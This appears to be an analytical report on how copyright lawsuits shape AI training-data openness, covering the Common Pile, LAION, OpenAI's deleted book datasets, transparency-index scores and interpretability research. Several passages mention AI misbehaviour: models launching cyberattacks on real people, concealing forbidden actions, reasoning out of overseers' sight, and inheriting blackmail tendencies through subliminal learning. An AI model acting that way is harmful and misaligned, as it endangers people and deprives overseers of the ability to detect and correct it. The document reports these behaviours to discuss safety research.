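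To test the collection, the team trained two models with 7 billion weights, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They did about as well as leading models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. In a smaller test, models trained on the Common Pile matched models trained on the original Pile but did worse than models trained on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. EleutherAI thinks FineWeb did better because its creators started with far more text and could keep only the best. The Common Pile is therefore a good replacement for the Pile in research, but nobody has used it to match the strongest commercial models. Qwen 3, EleutherAI's example of the state of the art, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the 2-trillion-token Comma model.

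### Which studies need open training data

EleutherAI argues that research on memorisation, privacy, bias, data selection and how models change during training is impossible without access to training data. This is slightly too strong for memorisation, since Cooper and colleagues extracted books from Meta's Llama models without seeing Meta's datasets. But they chose their 200 books from Books3, so their study still depended on a dataset that rights holders had tried to remove from the internet.

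How much a researcher loses without the Pile depends on the question:

| Question | What the researcher needs | Can the Common Pile replace the Pile? |
|---|---|---|
| How much text has a model memorised? | The text and the model | Yes for open text, but not for recent bestsellers |
| Does repeating a document make a model memorise it? | Text with known repeats, and a random sample kept out of training | Yes, if the researcher trains a new model |
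| Did a model train on its exam questions? | A searchable copy of that model's own training data | Only for models trained on the Common Pile |
| Does one model design learn better than another? | The same dataset for both | Yes |
| Does a finished model have a hidden tendency? | The model's weights | Neither is necessary |

The last row covers a good deal of interpretability research. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. In a test where AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it,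 and could succeed even without the model's training data.

An auditor could use such a tool to discover that a model has a bad tendency, but would still need the training data to find which examples caused it. Open data is also important for checking developers' safety claims. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that companies were warning about their models' knowledge of dangerous weapons without disclosing how they filtered such material out of their pretraining data, so auditors could not check the filtering.

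The ability to check old results is the hardest thing to replace. Repeating the analysis by Wei and colleagues requires the text that Pythia trained on. Copies of the Pile still exist, but a university's lawyers may not want a researcher to download pirated books from a file-sharing service.

Researchers starting new work can use alternatives such as the OLMo models and their public training data. EleutherAI also names Hugging Face, Zyphra and LLM360 as organisations that have resisted the trend towards secrecy, but it says the number of public datasets has grown much more slowly than the number of public models.

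### LAION: a dataset its creators could repair

The German non-profit LAION publishes datasets for training image generators. Its largest, LAION-5B, appeared in March 2022 with more than 5 billion pairs of images and captions, and Stability AI used it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION publishes links rather than the images themselves, which researchers download from the original websites.

LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset because of suspected links to child sexual abuse material, not because of a copyright dispute. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 such links, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION released a cleaned version eight months later. A German photographer had sued LAION in April 2023 to have his pictures removed, but a court in Hamburg dismissed his claim in September 2024 in a ruling on the EU's exceptions for text and data mining.

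LAION could fix its dataset by deleting links, but EleutherAI had distributed the text of the books, so it had to remove them or get permission to use them. A collection of links carries less copyright risk, but it is worse for research because websites change and pictures disappear. Two researchers who download from the same links a year apart may get different data.

The Stanford researchers were also able to find the abuse material only because LAION had published its links. A company that kept the same links private would have avoided the scandal while training its models on the same pictures. Developers therefore have reasons beyond copyright to keep their data secret, though in this case secrecy would have protected only the developer.

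### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

A developer can also delete a dataset before outsiders can study it. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* reports that OpenAI created two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, from pirated LibGen books and deleted both before the current litigation began. OpenAI said it deleted them because of "non-use".

The authors suing OpenAI wanted to see what its staff and lawyers had written about the decision. OpenAI refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege, for three reasons:

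- it had given "non-use" as a reason while claiming that all its reasons were privileged
- it had kept changing what it claimed was privileged
- it had put its own good faith in question by denying that it infringed wilfully

She ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 communications about the deletion and all internal references to LibGen, and to let the authors question its in-house lawyers.

Judge Stein overturned the whole order on February 6, 2026. He held that a company can state a fact about what it did without giving up privilege over related legal advice. He also distinguished between denying wilful infringement, which the authors have to prove, and claiming to have acted in good faith. OpenAI has said it will not offer evidence about its state of mind at trial. But Stein criticised some of OpenAI's wording as "inartful" and found that the company had wrongly instructed a witness not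 to answer questions about facts that weren't privileged.

The public record therefore shows that OpenAI deleted the datasets and what reason it gave, but not whether fear of a lawsuit played a part. The plaintiffs also tried to get the communications by arguing that the communications were used to help commit or conceal criminal copyright infringement, but both judges found too little evidence for that. Stein's ruling doesn't confirm OpenAI's explanation either, because he decided only whether the communications could stay confidential.

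Whatever the motive, nobody can now search those datasets to explain how a model behaves. The Bartz settlement created a similar problem by requiring Anthropic to destroy its pirated files. A developer could reduce the damage by keeping a catalogue of what it deleted and which models had trained on it. An auditor could then buy and examine the listed books. But after Bartz, a company with pirated files has good reason not to keep such a catalogue unless the law requires it or protects the company from the consequences.

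### Does litigation explain the secrecy?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it names its main sources of licensed data. The scores come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

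| Year | Companies | Average total out of 100 | Scores related to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Data 20%, data labour 17% |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Data access 7% |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Data acquisition 31%, data properties 15% |

The last column cannot show a trend because the categories cover different things. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Participation also changed. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, which often contained new information, but in 2025 only seven did. The researchers relied on public material for the other six, which probably lowered those companies' scores.

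Comparing scores within a year is safer. Developers have commercial reasons to hide both their data and the computing power they use for training, but copyright plaintiffs only care about the data. In 2023, companies scored 17% on computing power and 20% on data. In 2025, they scored 26% on computing power, which falls between the two scores for data. If lawsuits were the main cause of secrecy, we would expect companies to score much higher on computing power than on data, so competition or a general habit of secrecy probably explains a large part of the silence about data too.

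The differences between companies are also hard to explain by lawsuits alone. On data acquisition, OpenAI scored 8%, Anthropic 25%, and Google and Meta 33% each, and all four were defendants in copyright cases. But Alibaba and DeepSeek scored only 17%, and Mistral scored zero, while IBM scored 100%. Wan and colleagues conclude that litigation discourages openness about data but that a company's own choices matter a great deal. Openness may have been easier for IBM because it sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying.

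There is some evidence on the other side. Five companies disclosed how much data they used, more than disclosed any other property of the data, such as the mix of subjects. The total size is of little use to a plaintiff. A description of the contents could be very useful to one, but it could be just as useful to a competitor.

EleutherAI says researchers at some companies told it that lawsuits had stopped them from releasing work on data. It also says litigation has made developers much less transparent but has done little to change where they get their data. This testimony is second-hand, and EleutherAI had its own dataset taken down, but the researchers were in a position to know. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, which came out of a 2024 meeting held by Mozilla and EleutherAI, states more cautiously that people commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason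 for disclosing less.

Two lawsuits give AI developers a reason to publish less about their training data. A 2021 Anthropic research paper described a training dataset that came mostly from the Pile and was 32% "internet books". Authors later quoted both details in a complaint against the company, which alleged that "internet books" was industry code for pirated ones, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *anthropic sued for copying books to train claude*. In Mosaic, by contrast, the authors' first claim over DBRX failed because they had no such details.

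Lawsuits have therefore very likely made developers more secretive about data, but the scores for computing power suggest that many would have been secretive anyway.

### Does legal pressure improve interpretability research?

#### The case that it helps

Copyright disputes have made the study of memorisation more precise, because a court needs to know whether a particular book is in a particular model. Cooper and colleagues developed an extraction test for books, which a safety researcher could also use to look for memorised instructions for making a weapon.

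Litigation can also force a company to build tools it might not otherwise have built. OpenAI searched its training data for the news publishers, though it does not appear to have said whether its safety staff run similar searches.

The third benefit is money for attribution, as with STIM's licence and Warner's purchase of Sureel. But safety researchers have gained little from this so far, because Sureel keeps its method secret.

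#### The case that it distorts

Copyright law gives researchers a reason to concentrate on verbatim text, which is often the easiest kind of influence to trace. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out in *GhostBusters* that simple methods, such as asking a language model to read the documents, can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the training data. Tracing a behaviour is much harder when its cause is subtle and spread across many examples, and a plaintiff would have no reason to pay for research on this problem. For example, a model trained on another model's replies can inherit tendencies such as blackmail even after the developer has removed every reply that obviously shows them, as in subliminal learning.

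Legal pressure also draws effort into output filters, and privilege can keep a company's memorisation studies out of public view.

This argument is convincing about access to data but much less convincing about how researchers choose topics. In November 2026, with well over a hundred copyright suits under way, Rosser and colleagues still published a study of how models inherit unwanted traits. The music industry may have funded attribution research that nobody would have done otherwise, in which case it took nothing away from safety research. Showing a distortion would require evidence that researchers or funds had moved from safety problems to copyright problems.

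#### The case that laboratories set their own priorities

The interpretability teams at two large developers have recently explained why they changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

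One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a developer who only reads a model's written reasoning may miss a problem. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, including launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why, so tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes has become one of the team's main projects. This safety work has created demand for some of the same tools that copyright plaintiffs want.

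Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems they could solve directly, where they could measure their progress. They say they judged this the best way to help advanced AI go well.

These statements are good evidence of what the teams think is important but weaker evidence about legal influence, because a company being sued is unlikely to announce that its lawyers shaped its research. Lawyers could also let a team choose its questions and then stop it from publishing the answers, as the researchers who spoke to EleutherAI described.

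On this evidence, legal risk probably affects which data outsiders can inspect and which results companies publish more than it affects which questions interpretability teams choose. This still seriously harms safety research, because outsiders can't check a developer's explanation of its model's behaviour without seeing the data.

### How to measure the effect

EleutherAI does not say how many researchers it spoke to, and Wan and colleagues measured how much companies disclose, not research. Neither source can show how many studies the lawsuits prevented or funded.

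A better study could take advantage of plaintiffs having sued different companies at different times. Researchers would collect the papers and model documentation that, say, 20 developers published between 2020 and 2026, and record whether each document described the training data and the computing power. They would then compare the change in disclosure at companies after their first copyright suit with the change over the same period at companies that nobody had sued.

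Suppose the share of documents describing the data falls by 35 percentage points at the sued companies, while the share describing computing power falls by 25. At the other companies the falls are 20 and 15 points. The estimated effect of being sued is:

(35 − 25) − (20 − 15) = 5 percentage points

In this example, researchers who made only a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 35-point fall to the lawsuits, though most of it has other causes. The estimate of 5 points could still be too low, because a company may stop describing its data when it sees a competitor sued. The researchers could check for this by looking for sudden changes across the industry after major events, such as class certification in Bartz.

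Measuring the effect on research topics would take different evidence. Readers who don't know the study's purpose could sort papers on attribution and memorisation by stated motive, such as copyright, privacy or safety. Authors may mention copyright only because it is in the news, so the study should also record who funded the work. If funding for copyright research has drawn people away from safety, researchers who took it should have gone on to publish fewer safety papers than similar researchers who did not.

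Finally, an anonymous survey could ask researchers at AI companies whether a lawyer had ever stopped, delayed or changed one of their papers, and what the paper was about. This would include studies that were never published, which a count of published papers would miss. The survey should ask the same questions about managers worried about competitors, because a researcher may not know which concern decided the matter.
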